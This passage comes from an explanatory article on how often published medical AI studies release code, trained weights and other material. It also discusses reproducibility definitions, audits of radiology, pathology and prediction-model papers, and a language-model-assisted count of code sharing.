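# Code and model availability in published medical AI: what is released and what still runs

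## What others need to run a published medical model

A medical AI model is a computer program that takes data about a patient, such as a scan or blood tests, and returns a prediction, which may be a diagnosis, a risk of dying or an outline around a tumour. Researchers fit the model to data from past patients, measure how well it does on other patients, and publish the results. The paper describes the model. Anything else that others need to run or rebuild it, such as code, settings, sample data or files of learned numbers, is called an artefact.

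This matters to patients because a model that does well where it was developed can do worse on other scanners and other people. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) cites a study in which nearly half of the deep learning models lost at least some performance on outside data. To learn how well a model works on its own patients, a hospital has to obtain the model and run it on their data.

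### Following one chest X-ray

*Deep Learning to Estimate Cardiovascular Risk From Chest Radiographs* (Weiss, Raghu and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, from one routine chest X-ray. It is intended for people whose records lack the values that the usual risk calculator needs. The model is a deep learning model, meaning a neural network that turns pixels into a prediction through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers, called weights, that the arithmetic uses. The group shares its files in circ-ml's *CXR-CVD-Risk* repository, an online folder of code and related material on the website GitHub. Lee and colleagues single it out as an example of successful sharing.

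Users first need the preprocessing code, which turns an X-ray into the kind of image the network was trained on. circ-ml gives the commands that convert a hospital image file to PNG, trim its borders, stretch its brightness and shrink it until the shorter side is 512 pixels, along with the version numbers of the conversion programs. Many of the training X-rays, which came from a cancer screening trial, were sideways. The group trained a second network to spot them, and the repository also includes its list of rotated files.

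Preprocessing choices like these are hard for outside users to guess. *TorchXRayVision* (2021), an open-source library of chest X-ray datasets and models, rescales every pixel to a value between −1024 and 1024, a range whose origin the paper describes as arbitrary. The library scales from the full range the file format allows rather than from each image's darkest and brightest pixels, because the latter would change the contrast. A user who scaled from each image's own pixels would give the network images unlike those it was trained on, and would probably see no error message.

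Users also need the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers that process the pixels. Many chest X-ray models use DenseNet-121, a standard network of 121 layers. Users need little more than the name of a standard architecture, since public libraries contain it, but they need code for a custom one. That code is part of the inference code, the program that applies a trained model to a new patient's data. Inference code relies on outside libraries, called dependencies, usually in particular versions. The *CXR-CVD-Risk* code was tested with version 2.5.3 of the fastai library, but its installation commands don't specify a version, so a new user may well get a later release.

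To use a published network, others also need its pretrained weights, which are stored in a separate file. Users of *CXR-CVD-Risk* download the weights from Dropbox, a commercial file-sharing service, and copy them into a folder named "models". Weight files can be large. Those for the official model for CheXpert, a Stanford chest X-ray dataset, take up 6 gigabytes, and *TorchXRayVision* stores them on Academic Torrents and the Internet Archive.

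One command then takes the folder of images, the weights and the name of an output file, and writes the results. A *TorchXRayVision* model returns up to 18 scores per image, perhaps 0.36 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and 0.72 for consolidation, and the user needs the list of findings in the right order to know which score belongs to which finding. The user also needs a cut-off above which a score counts as a positive finding. The library has a preset cut-off c for each disease and rescales the raw score x so that c becomes 0.5. Scores up to c become x / 2c, and higher ones become 1 − (1 − x) / (2(1 − c)). If c is 0.1, a raw score of 0.1 becomes 0.5 and a raw score of 0.55 becomes 0.75. Someone who did not know c and applied a cut-off of 0.5 to the raw scores would miss every patient with a raw score between 0.1 and 0.5.

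In *An Open-Source Reproduction and Enhancement of CheXNet for Chest X-ray Disease Classification*, Strick, Garcia Padilla and colleagues (2025) rebuilt CheXNet from its published description. CheXNet is a well-known 2017 model that looks for 14 findings, and its developers reported that it beat radiologists at detecting pneumonia. Strick and colleagues found no cut-offs in the CheXNet paper, so they used 0.5 for every finding, which they later judged too high. Their copy ranked patients with a hernia well, with an AUC of 0.925 (the probability that a random patient with the finding scores higher than a random patient without it). But at the 0.5 cut-off it flagged none of the true hernia cases, so its F1 score for hernia was zero.

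### A row of coefficients or a file of weights

Older kinds of model require much less. A logistic regression multiplies each fact about the patient by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−z). An invented example has a constant of −6 and coefficients of 0.05 per year of age and 0.7 for smoking. A 60-year-old smoker gets z = −6 + 3 + 0.7 = −2.3, a risk of about 9%. All three of the model's numbers fit in a small table, and a reader can run it on a pocket calculator. A neural network has millions of such numbers, too many for a journal to print usefully.

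Lee and colleagues build this difference into their definition of an available model. They count a regression as available if the paper gives the formula, a nomogram (a chart for reading off the result), or the predictors with their coefficients or odds ratios. They count a deep learning model as available if both the inference code and the weights are accessible, or the weights alone where the architecture is standard. The rule for regressions is a little generous, because odds ratios without the constant let a reader rank patients by risk but not calculate any patient's risk. Even so, researchers routinely publish these details for regressions, while they seldom release weights for deep learning models.

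### Why training code does not bring the model back

Some authors share only their training code, the program that fits a model to data. Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can recreate the published model from this code without the original data and the hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. Both are obstacles to recreating *CXR-CVD-Risk*. A data use agreement bars its developers from sharing the trial X-rays, so others must apply for them to the US National Cancer Institute and an imaging research network. The developers also drew the hyperparameters at random from given ranges for each of the five networks they trained, and kept two of the networks.

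Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi (2020), in *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care*, point out that even with the same code and data, training gives different weights each time unless the researcher fixes the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random numbers used in training. Software libraries also use default values for many settings that the code doesn't specify, and these defaults can change from one version to the next.

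Retraining a model can substantially change the scores of individual patients even when its AUC barely changes. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained CheXNet 50 times on the same public images, with the same starting weights and settings, changing only the order of the images. The AUC for pneumonia averaged 0.760, and 95% of the runs fell within a band 0.023 wide. However, one image ranked at the 48th percentile for pneumonia risk in one run and at the 95th in another, and on average an image's highest and lowest ranks were 43 percentile points apart. The AUC stayed stable because it averages over more than 22,000 test images, where individual shifts largely cancel out. Averaging the predictions of ten networks removed nearly 70% of the variation, but this produces a steadier new model and does not recover the original.

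Rebuilding a model from its paper can also change its results. The version by Strick and colleagues had a lower AUC than the original for 12 of the 14 findings, with an average of 0.79 against 0.84. For pneumonia, its AUC was 0.656, while the original paper reported 0.768 and Zech and colleagues got 0.760 using an open-source implementation. Different test images may explain part of that gap, and the rest probably comes from training choices that the paper does not specify. Outsiders cannot check the original study's comparison with radiologists, because the expert labels it used for 420 images were never released.

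### Technical, statistical and conceptual reproducibility

*Reproducibility in machine learning for health research* (McDermott, Wang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three things people mean when they call a study reproducible.

Technical reproducibility means that others obtain a paper's precise results under technically identical conditions, with the same code and data. In *Deep learning for blood glucose prediction*, Lu, Wagle and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight models that forecast the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes 30 minutes ahead. They excluded one because it had been trained on private data. The other seven had published errors between 16 and 19 mg/dL. Although the sample is small, the reproduced results were closer to the published ones when code was available. The error differed by at most 0.5 mg/dL for the four models with all or part of their code released,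 but was 1.1 to 1.8 mg/dL higher than published for the three without code.

A result is statistically reproducible if it holds when details that should not matter change, such as the random seed or which patients fall into the test set. Across the 50 versions of CheXNet, the model's AUC was reproducible in this sense, but the risk predicted for a particular patient often was not.

A result is conceptually reproducible if it holds in new circumstances that still fit the study's general description, such as other patients with the same disease. Lu and colleagues retrained their eight glucose models on data from 53 people whose diabetes was harder to control, and every model's error rose by 4.9 to 6.0 mg/dL. In 63 people with better control, the change in error ranged from a slight improvement to a rise of 2.5 mg/dL. Retraining tests the method, so a hospital that wants to use a finished model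 needs to test the same weights on new patients.

*Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026) argues that technical reproducibility comes first, because nobody can examine the other two kinds without code and data. That seems right for claims about a training method, but it is too strict for a finished model, because a hospital with the weights and working inference code can try the model on its own patients without seeing the original data.

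Definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" vary. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) calls a result reproduced when an independent group obtains it with the original authors' artefacts, and replicated when the group builds its own artefacts independently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the society used the two words the other way round until that year. Beam and colleagues reserve "replication" for studies that collect new data. In an earlier version of their scheme, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019), McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues called all three kinds "replicability". The rebuilt CheXNet was an attempt at replication by ACM's current definition, regardless of its title.

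### Seven questions between a claim and a result

Technical reproducibility can fail at many points, and it helps to take them in the order in which a user meets them:

1. Does the paper claim that its code is available? The claim usually stands in a code availability statement, the sentence on whether and where readers can get the code.
2. Does the link work?
3. Is there code behind it, or an empty folder?
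4. Are the weights there?
5. Does the software install, with all its dependencies?
6. Does it run, from an input image to an output?
7. Does it give the reported result?

Researchers who measure availability stop at different points on this list. Wu and colleagues searched papers for links to GitHub and similar sites, which roughly answers only the first question. They call their count an upper bound because the linked code may be incomplete or not run. Lee and colleagues opened the links and looked for weights, but did not test whether the code ran without errors or reproduced the published results.

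Suppose that 200 papers each describe a deep learning model for chest X-rays, and that a team checks each paper against the seven questions and drops it at the first "no". These numbers are invented.

| Question | Papers still in | Share of all 200 | Share of those that passed the question before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code claimed | 80 | 40% | 40% |
| Link works | 68 | 34% | 85% |
| Code behind the link | 60 | 30% | 88% |
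| Weights there | 24 | 12% | 40% |
| Installs | 18 | 9% | 75% |
| Runs | 14 | 7% | 78% |
| Gives the reported result | 8 | 4% | 57% |

An abstract could truthfully report that 40% of these papers share their code, that 12% share a usable model, or that 4% are reproducible. It could also report a success rate of 57% if the team counted only the models that ran. Readers therefore need to know what a percentage measures and what its denominator is.

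The seventh question also requires deciding how close a new result must be to the published one. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 three times and reached an average AUC of 0.798, compared with the 0.805 and 0.807 reported by two earlier teams. This was within the paper's tolerance of 0.01 but would have failed a tolerance of 0.005. The paper also repeated another team's comparison of five levels of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). All five scores fell within 0.01 of the published ones, but the fourth level scored lower than the third, whereas the other team had reported a tiny gain.

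Retrained models may score the same images somewhat differently, but someone who has the original weights and images can expect the scores to agree almost digit for digit. Checking this requires the original scores. The repository of *CXR-Risk*, a related model that estimates the risk of death over twelve years, includes a file of the model's scores for the X-rays in the trial's test set, so anyone who obtains the images can check them one by one.

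## Expert audits of medical AI papers

Most of the evidence on availability comes from small teams of experts who choose some journals and years, read every paper that fits, open the links and record what is there. The work is slow, so the samples rarely exceed a few hundred papers, but an expert can tell a trained network from a folder of plotting scripts. The audit by Lee and colleagues comes closest to what a hospital needs to know, because they looked for models that others could apply to new patients.

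### 268 radiology papers from 2022

Lee and colleagues screened 568 papers published in 2022 in the five clinical radiology journals with the highest impact factors that year (*Radiology*, *European Radiology*, *Investigative Radiology*, *Radiologia Medica* and *Diagnostic and Interventional Imaging*). They kept the 268 in which researchers had both developed and evaluated a model. They excluded papers that only tested an existing model, papers that used regression to study associations without predicting anything, and papers on models with a single input. *European Radiology* published 198 of the 268, so the results mainly describe that journal.

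Two radiologists who had experience developing AI models then reviewed the papers together. A regression model needed little more than its printed coefficients to count as available, while a deep learning model needed its weights and usually its inference code. The remaining 35 models were other types, such as support vector machines and decision trees.

By this definition, 107 of the 268 models (39.9%) were available. The rate was 73.3% for regression models (88 of 120), 11.5% for deep learning models (13 of 113) and 17.1% for other kinds (6 of 35). Twelve of the 13 available deep learning models came with both weights and inference code, and the other came with only weights for a standard architecture.

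Authors provided training code for 25 of the 113 deep learning studies (22.1%), almost twice the number for which they released a model that others could use. An auditor who counted training code as sharing would therefore have reported a sharing rate of at least 22% for the same papers.

Lee and colleagues did not count one borderline case, a model that measures body composition on CT scans. Its developers offered the trained networks on request and answered when Lee and colleagues wrote to them, but they required a model sharing agreement that limited how others could use the networks. Counting this model would have raised the deep learning rate to 12.4% (14 of 113).

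None of the 17 deep learning models for X-rays or mammograms was available. At the average availability rate, we would expect about two, and the chance of finding none would be roughly one in eight, so this is weak evidence that X-ray researchers share less than others.

Thirteen is a small count, and the rate could easily have come out somewhat differently. If one treats the 113 papers as a sample of similar work, the 95% interval around 11.5% runs from about 7% to 19%. This is Wilson's interval, which suits small counts. With p = 13/113, n = 113 and z = 1.96, its two ends are

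(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The interval is irrelevant to the five journals in 2022, since Lee and colleagues tried to read every eligible paper. It matters to anyone who applies the figure to other journals or years, but it accounts only for chance. Those journals and years may also differ in ways the interval doesn't cover.

### Why 39.9% and 11.5% do not conflict

The overall rate is an average of the rates for the three kinds of model, weighted by the number of papers of each kind:

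(120 × 73.3% + 113 × 11.5% + 35 × 17.1%) / 268 = 39.9%.

Of the 107 available radiology models, 88 were regressions. If the journals had instead published 200 deep learning models, 40 regressions and 28 models of other kinds, and each kind had been shared at its actual rate, 21% of the models would have been available rather than 40%. The 40% figure therefore misleads readers who take "AI model" to mean a neural network.

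The mix of models also distorts other comparisons within the audit. Studies with at least 1,000 people in their development data released a model least often, in 6 of 36 cases, but 30 of those 36 studies used deep learning. Of those 30, 4 (13%) released their model, slightly above the average for deep learning. Comparisons between journals have the same problem. *Radiologia Medica* had the highest overall rate, 13 of 20, although none of its three deep learning models was available.

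Lee and colleagues used logistic regression to separate these influences. After adjustment for journal, type of scan, size of the data and several other factors, the odds of a regression model being available were 17 times those for the "other" group (95% interval 5.5 to 53). The interval is wide because the "other" group contained only six available models. Studies that tested their model on outside data were also more likely to release it (odds ratio 2.5). Among the deep learning studies, 8 of the 46 with outside testing released a model, compared with 5 of the 67 without.

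### Formulas whose inputs need software

A reader can use a printed formula only if they can obtain its inputs. Age and smoking status are easy to obtain, but many radiology models use radiomic features, which are measurements of shape, brightness and texture that software calculates from an outlined region of a scan. Of the 268 studies, 106 used a radiomics package.

*Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (2026) points out that nominally equivalent features can differ materially between software packages because the packages prepare images and implement the calculations differently. A hospital that enters numbers from one package into a formula fitted to numbers from another may get a wrong risk estimate with no sign of the error.

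Lee and colleagues therefore repeated their count under a stricter rule that also required a model to use only open-source software for preparing images and extracting features. The number of models that qualified fell from 107 to 63, or 23.5% of the 268. Among deep learning models, it fell only from 13 to 11, or 9.7% of the 113. So 42 of the 44 models that dropped out were regressions or other models that were not deep learning. A model that fits in a small table has less of an advantage when its inputs have to be computed with software.

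The strict figure may be too low for some users. Seven of the 44 models depended on in-house or unspecified software, so outsiders cannot run them. The other 37 needed commercial products that a hospital might already own, and allowing those raises the rate to 37.3%. Lee and colleagues also tried exempting the software that outlines the region of interest, because they considered the choice of program less important there. With that exemption and otherwise only open-source software, 85 of the 268 models qualified (31.7%).

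*Towards reproducible radiomics research* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap between formulas and code in 257 radiomics papers published by six radiology journals in 2021 and 2022. Half of the papers (128) gave the model's formula or the coefficients of its features, which makes a model available by the definition Lee and colleagues use for regressions. Only 20 papers (8%) shared code, 16 shared their data or used public data, and 7 shared both code and data.

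### What earlier auditors counted

Earlier audits report rates from 5% to 52%. Much of that spread comes from what the auditors accepted as sharing and where they looked.

McDermott and colleagues annotated 511 papers from machine learning conferences held between 2017 and 2019. Some were about health, and the rest, from computer vision, language processing and general machine learning, served as a comparison. They counted any public release of code. About 21% of the health papers released code, compared with about 39% in computer vision and 48% in language processing. They had examined just over 100 health papers in an earlier version of the work.

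They counted public data separately. About 55% of the health papers used a public dataset, compared with more than 90% in both computer vision and language processing. Health Exec's news summary, *Healthcare AI takes another jab to the jaw*, merged the two health figures and reported that 55% of the papers both used public datasets and made their code available. That is more than two and a half times the true code rate.

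The separate figures for data and code show something the merged figure hides, which is that at least 34% of the health papers used public data but released no code, even if every paper that released code also used public data. Patient confidentiality can hardly have stopped those authors from sharing their code.

Some auditors also judged whether the code was good enough to use. *Code and Data Sharing Practices in the Radiology Artificial Intelligence Literature* (Venkatesh, Santomartino and colleagues, 2022) examined 218 AI papers published from 2017 to 2021 in the journals of the Radiological Society of North America. According to Lee and colleagues, 73 of these papers (34%) shared code, but only 24 (11%) shared code that others could replicate, about a third of those that shared any.

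Simkó, Garpebring and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of the Methods in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning*, examined all 316 full papers that the conference Medical Imaging with Deep Learning (MIDL) accepted between 2018 and 2022, and found a public repository for 163 (52%). They checked each repository for a list of dependencies, training code, evaluation code, a trained model, documentation and a licence. They called a paper repeatable if it had training code, listed its dependencies and used a public dataset on which others could train. By that test, 22% of all the papers were repeatable. They give the number as 64 in the text, but their yearly results add up to 69, and only 69 fits the percentages they print.

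A paper can be repeatable in this sense without its model being available in Lee and colleagues' sense, since retraining gives a similar network rather than the one in the paper. *CXR-CVD-Risk* would count as available but probably not repeatable, because its training X-rays are not freely downloadable.

The MIDL figures are also unusual in covering five successive years. The share of papers with a repository rose from 30% in 2018 to 74% in 2022. Simkó and colleagues saw no improvement in the quality of the repositories, and the yearly figures mostly support this. About 29% of the repositories contained a trained model in 2018 and 22% in 2022. But because more papers had a repository, the share of all papers that were repeatable rose from 5 of 47 to 32 of 98, and the share with a trained model rose from 4 of 47 to 16 of 98.

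In *Built to Last?*, Wagner, Matek and colleagues (2023) examined 160 pathology papers on deep learning models that analyse scanned tissue slides, published from January 2019 to March 2021. They found public code for 41 (26%), of which 20 (12.5% of the whole sample) also released model weights. Twenty-seven of the 41 repositories had instructions for running the code or training the model, and 21 stated the computing requirements or supplied an environment to run it in. Fewer than half had a licence. Without one, ordinary copyright law applies and others have no clear right to reuse the code.

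Code sharing in pathology varied greatly by task. Eight of 13 papers that predicted genetic changes from tissue images shared code, compared with only 4 of 38 on grading, staging or survival. Wagner and colleagues suggest that an early, influential paper on genetic prediction set an example by releasing well-documented code, which later groups followed. With 13 papers, this is only a plausible guess, but if it is right, habits within a small research community have a large influence on code sharing.

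The rates for trained models are much closer together than the rates for code, even though the three teams audited different literatures. Lee and colleagues found usable deep learning models in 11.5% of papers from clinical radiology journals, Wagner and colleagues found weights in 12.5% of pathology papers, and the results of Simkó and colleagues imply a trained model in 13% (41 of 316) of papers from MIDL, a technical conference. Wagner and colleagues looked for weights only where there was code, and Simkó and colleagues accepted a single trained model from papers that presented several. Some of the agreement may be luck, since each figure has an uncertainty of several percentage points. The other two teams had already counted trained models in neighbouring fields when Lee and colleagues described their study as the first to examine deep learning models from this angle.

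The lowest rates of code release come from narrower samples. In *Reproducibility of Deep Learning Algorithms Developed for Medical Imaging Analysis*, Moassefi, Rouzrokh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers published in the *Journal of Digital Imaging* between January 2020 and January 2022. They searched the PDFs for "code", "GitHub" and "share", and found public code for four papers (5%), though their abstract gives the number as five. A review of head CT models, cited by Lee and colleagues, found open-source code for 7 of 83 papers (8%). Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022) had the widest sample in radiology, with 535 deep learning studies from 2015 to 2019. Their paper, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reports that either the source code or the model was freely available for 76 studies (14%). They counted the two together, so their figure doesn't show how many studies released weights.

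The table lists the main results in order of the date of the earliest paper each audit covers, with a separate row for each criterion. It also includes a review of cervical cancer models.

| Study | Field | Papers from | Sample | Criterion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT review cited by Lee and colleagues | AI for CT scans of the head | 2000–2021 | 83 | Open-source code | 7 (8%) |
| Kelly and colleagues | Deep learning in radiology | 2015–2019 | 535 | Source code or model freely available | 76 (14%) |
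| Vazquez and colleagues | Cervical cancer | 2015–April 2025 | 153 | Code available | 6 (4%) |
| McDermott and colleagues | Machine learning for health, conference papers | 2017–2019 | Health papers among 511 | Code released | about 21% |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | AI in the journals of one radiology society | 2017–2021 | 218 | Any code | 73 (34%) |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | Same papers | 2017–2021 | 218 | Code that others could replicate | 24 (11%) |
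| Simkó and colleagues | MIDL conference | 2018–2022 | 316 | Public repository | 163 (52%) |
| Simkó and colleagues | Same papers | 2018–2022 | 316 | Training code, dependencies and public data | 69 (22%) |
| Simkó and colleagues | Same papers | 2018–2022 | 316 | Trained model | 41 (13%) |
| Wagner and colleagues | Deep learning in pathology | January 2019–March 2021 | 160 | Public code | 41 (26%) |
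| Wagner and colleagues | Same papers | January 2019–March 2021 | 160 | Public code and weights | 20 (12.5%) |
| Moassefi and colleagues | Deep learning in one imaging journal | January 2020–January 2022 | 80 | Public code | 4 (5%) |
| Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues | Radiomics | 2021–2022 | 257 | Formula or coefficients | 128 (50%) |
| Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues | Same papers | 2021–2022 | 257 | Code | 20 (8%) |
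| Lee and colleagues | Five radiology journals, all models | 2022 | 268 | Available model | 107 (39.9%) |
| Lee and colleagues | Same journals, deep learning only | 2022 | 113 | Available model | 13 (11.5%) |
| Lee and colleagues | Same journals, deep learning only | 2022 | 113 | Available model, open-source preprocessing | 11 (9.7%) |
| Lee and colleagues | Same journals, deep learning only | 2022 | 113 | Training code | 25 (22.1%) |

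The rows of the table can't be read as a trend, because only the MIDL rates were measured by one team with one method over several years. MIDL is a technical conference, and the people who submit to it are not typical of medical researchers.

### Reviews of single diseases

Reviews of AI for a single disease often count how many studies shared code, and some cover more recent papers than the audits do. Vazquez, Rojas-García and colleagues (2025), in *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, collected 153 studies of cervical cancer published between January 2015 and April 2025. Code was available for 6 (4%) and unavailable for 145, which leaves two unaccounted for. Of the 153 studies, 138 date from 2019 to 2024, so old papers do not explain the low rate.

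The figure deserves less weight than those from dedicated audits because code was only one of more than two dozen items on the reviewers' extraction form. The sample also mixes deep learning with older methods in unclear proportions, since the share of deep learning studies is 48.4% in the abstract and 61.2% in the results section. The 4% rate is not comparable with Lee and colleagues' 39.9%, because Lee and colleagues counted a printed regression formula as an available model, while Vazquez and colleagues counted code.

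*Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer's disease detection* (Resen, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 studies from a search that ran from 2010 to June 2025, but its availability counts include only 30 of them. It sorts those 30 into groups of 8, 6 and 16, and reports the groups as 27%, 20% and 53%. The group of 8 is only 11% of all 70 studies. Because the counts leave out the other 40 studies, they do not yield an availability rate for the whole review.

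Other reviews also found little released code, but they don't make the estimate much more precise. *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson's disease* (2025) lists only seven papers with source code: two that used MRI scans, two that used recordings of how patients walk, and one each for voice, handwriting and the remaining types of data. It found none for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. *Natural language processing for mental health interventions* (2023) found code for 16 studies, or 15.7%, which implies a sample of 102. Data were available for 8 of them. Language data from mental health care are among the most sensitive medical data, so it is perhaps surprising that the code rate is no lower than in much of radiology.

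Recent evidence is scarcer for trained weights, since all three audits that counted them stop at papers from 2022. *A survey of transformer-based architectures in medical image analysis* (2026) looked at code and weights for newer kinds of network and found that access still varied greatly between them, but it covered only selected methods and so gives no rate for the field. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (July 2026) still relied on the code and data counts for papers from 2021 and 2022. The share of authors who release weights may well have risen or fallen since 2022.

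### What a reader can and cannot check

An auditor can answer the first four of the seven questions, the last of which is whether the weights are available, by reading a paper and opening its links. The answers depend on when the auditor checks. Simkó and colleagues checked the 2022 MIDL papers about a month before the conference and found nine empty repositories. When they looked again a month after the conference, authors had changed four of them. Across all five years, 13 repositories were empty or had broken links. Lee and colleagues registered their audit in 2024, when the links they checked were already about two years old. Some authors may have added files by then, and some links may have stopped working.

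Audits also depend on judgements that another team might make differently. Lee and colleagues' two radiologists decided by consensus, so their results do not show how often two people working separately would have disagreed about whether a model was available. With only 13 available deep learning models, each disputed case changes the rate by almost a percentage point. Moassefi and colleagues used a sounder procedure, in which two reviewers assessed each paper separately and a third settled conflicts. It does not prevent every error, however, as they reported two different totals for shared code.

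Reading papers and code cannot establish that a model works. Lee and colleagues ran no code and did not assess how well authors had described the required computing environment, so they would have counted a model as available if its files looked complete, even if its inference code crashed. Unless they missed some public releases, an outsider could therefore download and use at most 11.5% of these deep learning models. The MIDL label "repeatable" is also a prediction, because Simkó and colleagues did not train the models, which they name as the next step.

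Some of those forecasts would probably prove wrong. Simkó and colleagues polled 81 people at a MIDL event about using other researchers' repositories. Only three had never met any of the problems on the checklist, and 58% had met problems it does not cover, such as bugs, hardware differences and mixtures of programming languages. Most bugs appear only when someone runs the program, and when the Parkinson's reviewers tried to reproduce five papers, they could not get the published results for three.

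## Automated counts over thousands of papers

Researchers who survey thousands of papers use software for most of the reading. They either search the text for words such as "GitHub" or have a large language model answer questions about each paper. Larger samples reduce random error and make trends visible, but software makes mistakes that an expert reader would not, so a good automated count is checked against human readings.

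### Code in 3,967 prediction model studies

Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, used a language model to look for shared code in 3,967 studies of clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk from several facts about them. The figures below come from their April 2026 preprint. *Nature Medicine* has since published the study (Bwiza Gihana Deborah, *AI helps researchers investigate how thousands of medical studies share code*, 2026).

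The team started from every article in PubMed, the US index of medical papers, that cited TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI by 11 August 2025. TRIPOD is a guideline on what authors should report about a prediction model, and TRIPOD+AI is its 2024 update. Of the 6,658 articles, the team could not download 1,407 through PubMed's open-access collection, and another 1,284 did not develop, update or validate a model, which left 3,967. The models in these articles range from plain regressions to neural networks, and the team does not report rates separately for the two.

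In one count, 482 of 3,967 articles that cited a reporting guideline (12.2%) shared code. The rate for prediction research as a whole may well be lower, since authors who cite a reporting guideline probably take more care over reporting than those who don't.

Code sharing has become more common. In 2015 and 2016, 3 of 60 articles (5%) shared code, compared with 119 of 820 (14.5%) in 2024 and 74 of 468 (15.8%) in the part of 2025 that the search covered. The difference of 1.3 percentage points between 2024 and 2025 is too small to show a further rise, since its 95% interval runs from about −3 to +5. Papers that cited only TRIPOD+AI also raised the 2025 rate, as they made up 101 of the 468 articles but 30 of the 74 that shared code.

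The long rise in sharing may be slightly exaggerated. The team downloaded every repository at the time of the analysis, so an article from 2016 whose link had since died counted as not sharing. Older links have had more time to fail, which lowers the early rates more than the recent ones.

### From 522 claims to 82 repositories with version limits

The 12.2% combines two kinds of evidence. The language model found 522 articles that reported sharing code, of which 447 linked to a repository and 75 pointed to an appendix or supplement. The team then tried to download the 447 repositories. Their software could not handle the host for 27 links, and another 38 links did not resolve, typically because the repository was private, the address was malformed or the link led to a user's profile page. Two repositories contained no source code. The team inspected the remaining 380 more closely.

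Sounack and colleagues reached 482 by adding the 75 appendices and the 27 links on unsupported hosts to the 380 repositories, although they had not checked either group. They left out the 40 articles whose links did not resolve or led to no code. Their figure of 12.2% therefore falls between the 13.2% of articles that claim to share code and the 9.6% with code that the team saw. In the abstract, they describe the 482 as articles that "included code sharing statements", but 522 articles had such statements.

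| Stage | Articles | Share of all 3,967 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports shared code, by link or appendix | 522 | 13.2% |
| Counted as sharing code | 482 | 12.2% |
| Repository downloaded and contains code | 380 | 9.6% |
| Repository lists its dependencies | 143 | 3.6% |
| Repository limits their versions | 82 | 2.1% |
| Repository includes tests | 15 | 0.4% |

The lower rows matter most to someone who wants to install the software. Only 21.6% of the 380 repositories gave version limits for their dependencies, which is about 2% of all the articles. The share of articles could be slightly higher, because nobody inspected the 75 appendices or the 27 repositories on other hosts. If those were as well documented as the 380, it would be 2.6%.

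This small group includes some loose specifications, because the language model was instructed to accept any version constraint, including a minimum such as "2.0 or later". The share with exact versions is therefore probably below 2%.

### What the repositories contained

Of the 380 repositories, 80.5% had a README, the file meant to explain what a repository is for and how to use it, but only 52.1% had one that described both the purpose of the code and its expected outputs. Data or a sample dataset, which shows users what format the program expects, came with 37.1% of repositories. Only 35.3% had a licence, and licensed repositories were also a minority in the pathology audit.

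Only fifteen repositories (3.9%) had tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. Without tests, a user whose results look odd has no quick way to tell a faulty installation from a faulty model. Hardware requirements appeared in 8.4% of repositories.

Repositories did better on random seeds. Of the 286 whose code involved randomness, 64.3% fixed the seed. A fixed seed helps people retrain a model only if they also have the data, and most repositories included no data.

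Python appeared in 190 repositories and R, a language popular with statisticians, in 189. Python overtook R in 2023. Much of this code probably fits regression models. Lee and colleagues count a regression model as available if its coefficients are printed, even without code, so the 12.2% is not comparable with their 39.9%.

The study also doesn't measure how many trained networks a hospital could download. The researchers instructed the language model to report code repositories and ignore those that held only models or data. The software that prepared each repository for inspection then removed large binary files, including saved models. A paper whose weights were released without code could therefore have been counted as sharing nothing.

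### How well the language model read the papers

The team used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to find the links in each article's text, excluding figures, tables and appendices. A simple search for set phrases would have worked poorly, because 94.4% of the phrasings in availability statements occurred only once. Authors also put these statements in different places, most often in the data availability section or the methods.

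Two researchers read 500 randomly chosen articles and compared their answers with the model's. The answers agreed closely on whether an article belonged in the review. The researchers found 39 references to code, and the model returned the same reference for 36 of them (92.3%). With only 39 cases, the 95% interval is about 80% to 97%.

The model did better than that figure suggests. The team checked the three misses and found that one was the same Zenodo archive under a different address. The other two were an interactive web application and a government dataset, which the readers had recorded as code by mistake. The model also reported code in four articles where the readers had found none. In three of them, the readers had overlooked code in the supplement. The fourth linked to a GitHub repository of saved models for classifying types of high blood pressure. The readers had not counted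 it because it was not strictly analysis code, though saved models might be the most useful kind of release for a hospital.

Judging the repositories was harder. The readers and the model both assessed 29 of them and agreed every time on whether each had a README, a licence and tests, but they often disagreed on whether it listed its dependencies. The model found every dependency list that the readers found (a recall of 1.00), but the readers confirmed only 62% of the lists it reported (a precision of 0.62).

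If the model over-reported dependency lists at the same rate across all 380 repositories as in the sample, the share that list their dependencies is closer to 23% than to the reported 37.6%. The 21.6% figure for version limits seems more reliable, since the readers confirmed every such case the model reported in the sample, but that check covered only eight repositories. Precision for sample data was 0.71, so the reported 37.1% is probably too high as well. Sounack and colleagues acknowledge that such errors make sharing look better than it is.

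### Searching for the word "GitHub"

Wu and colleagues used a much simpler method on 2,610 papers about AI in healthcare published from 2018 to 2024. Of these, 2,082 came from PubMed and 528 from three conferences on machine learning for health. The team counted a paper as sharing code if its main text, excluding the references, mentioned GitHub, GitLab, Zenodo or Colab (a Google service for running code online).

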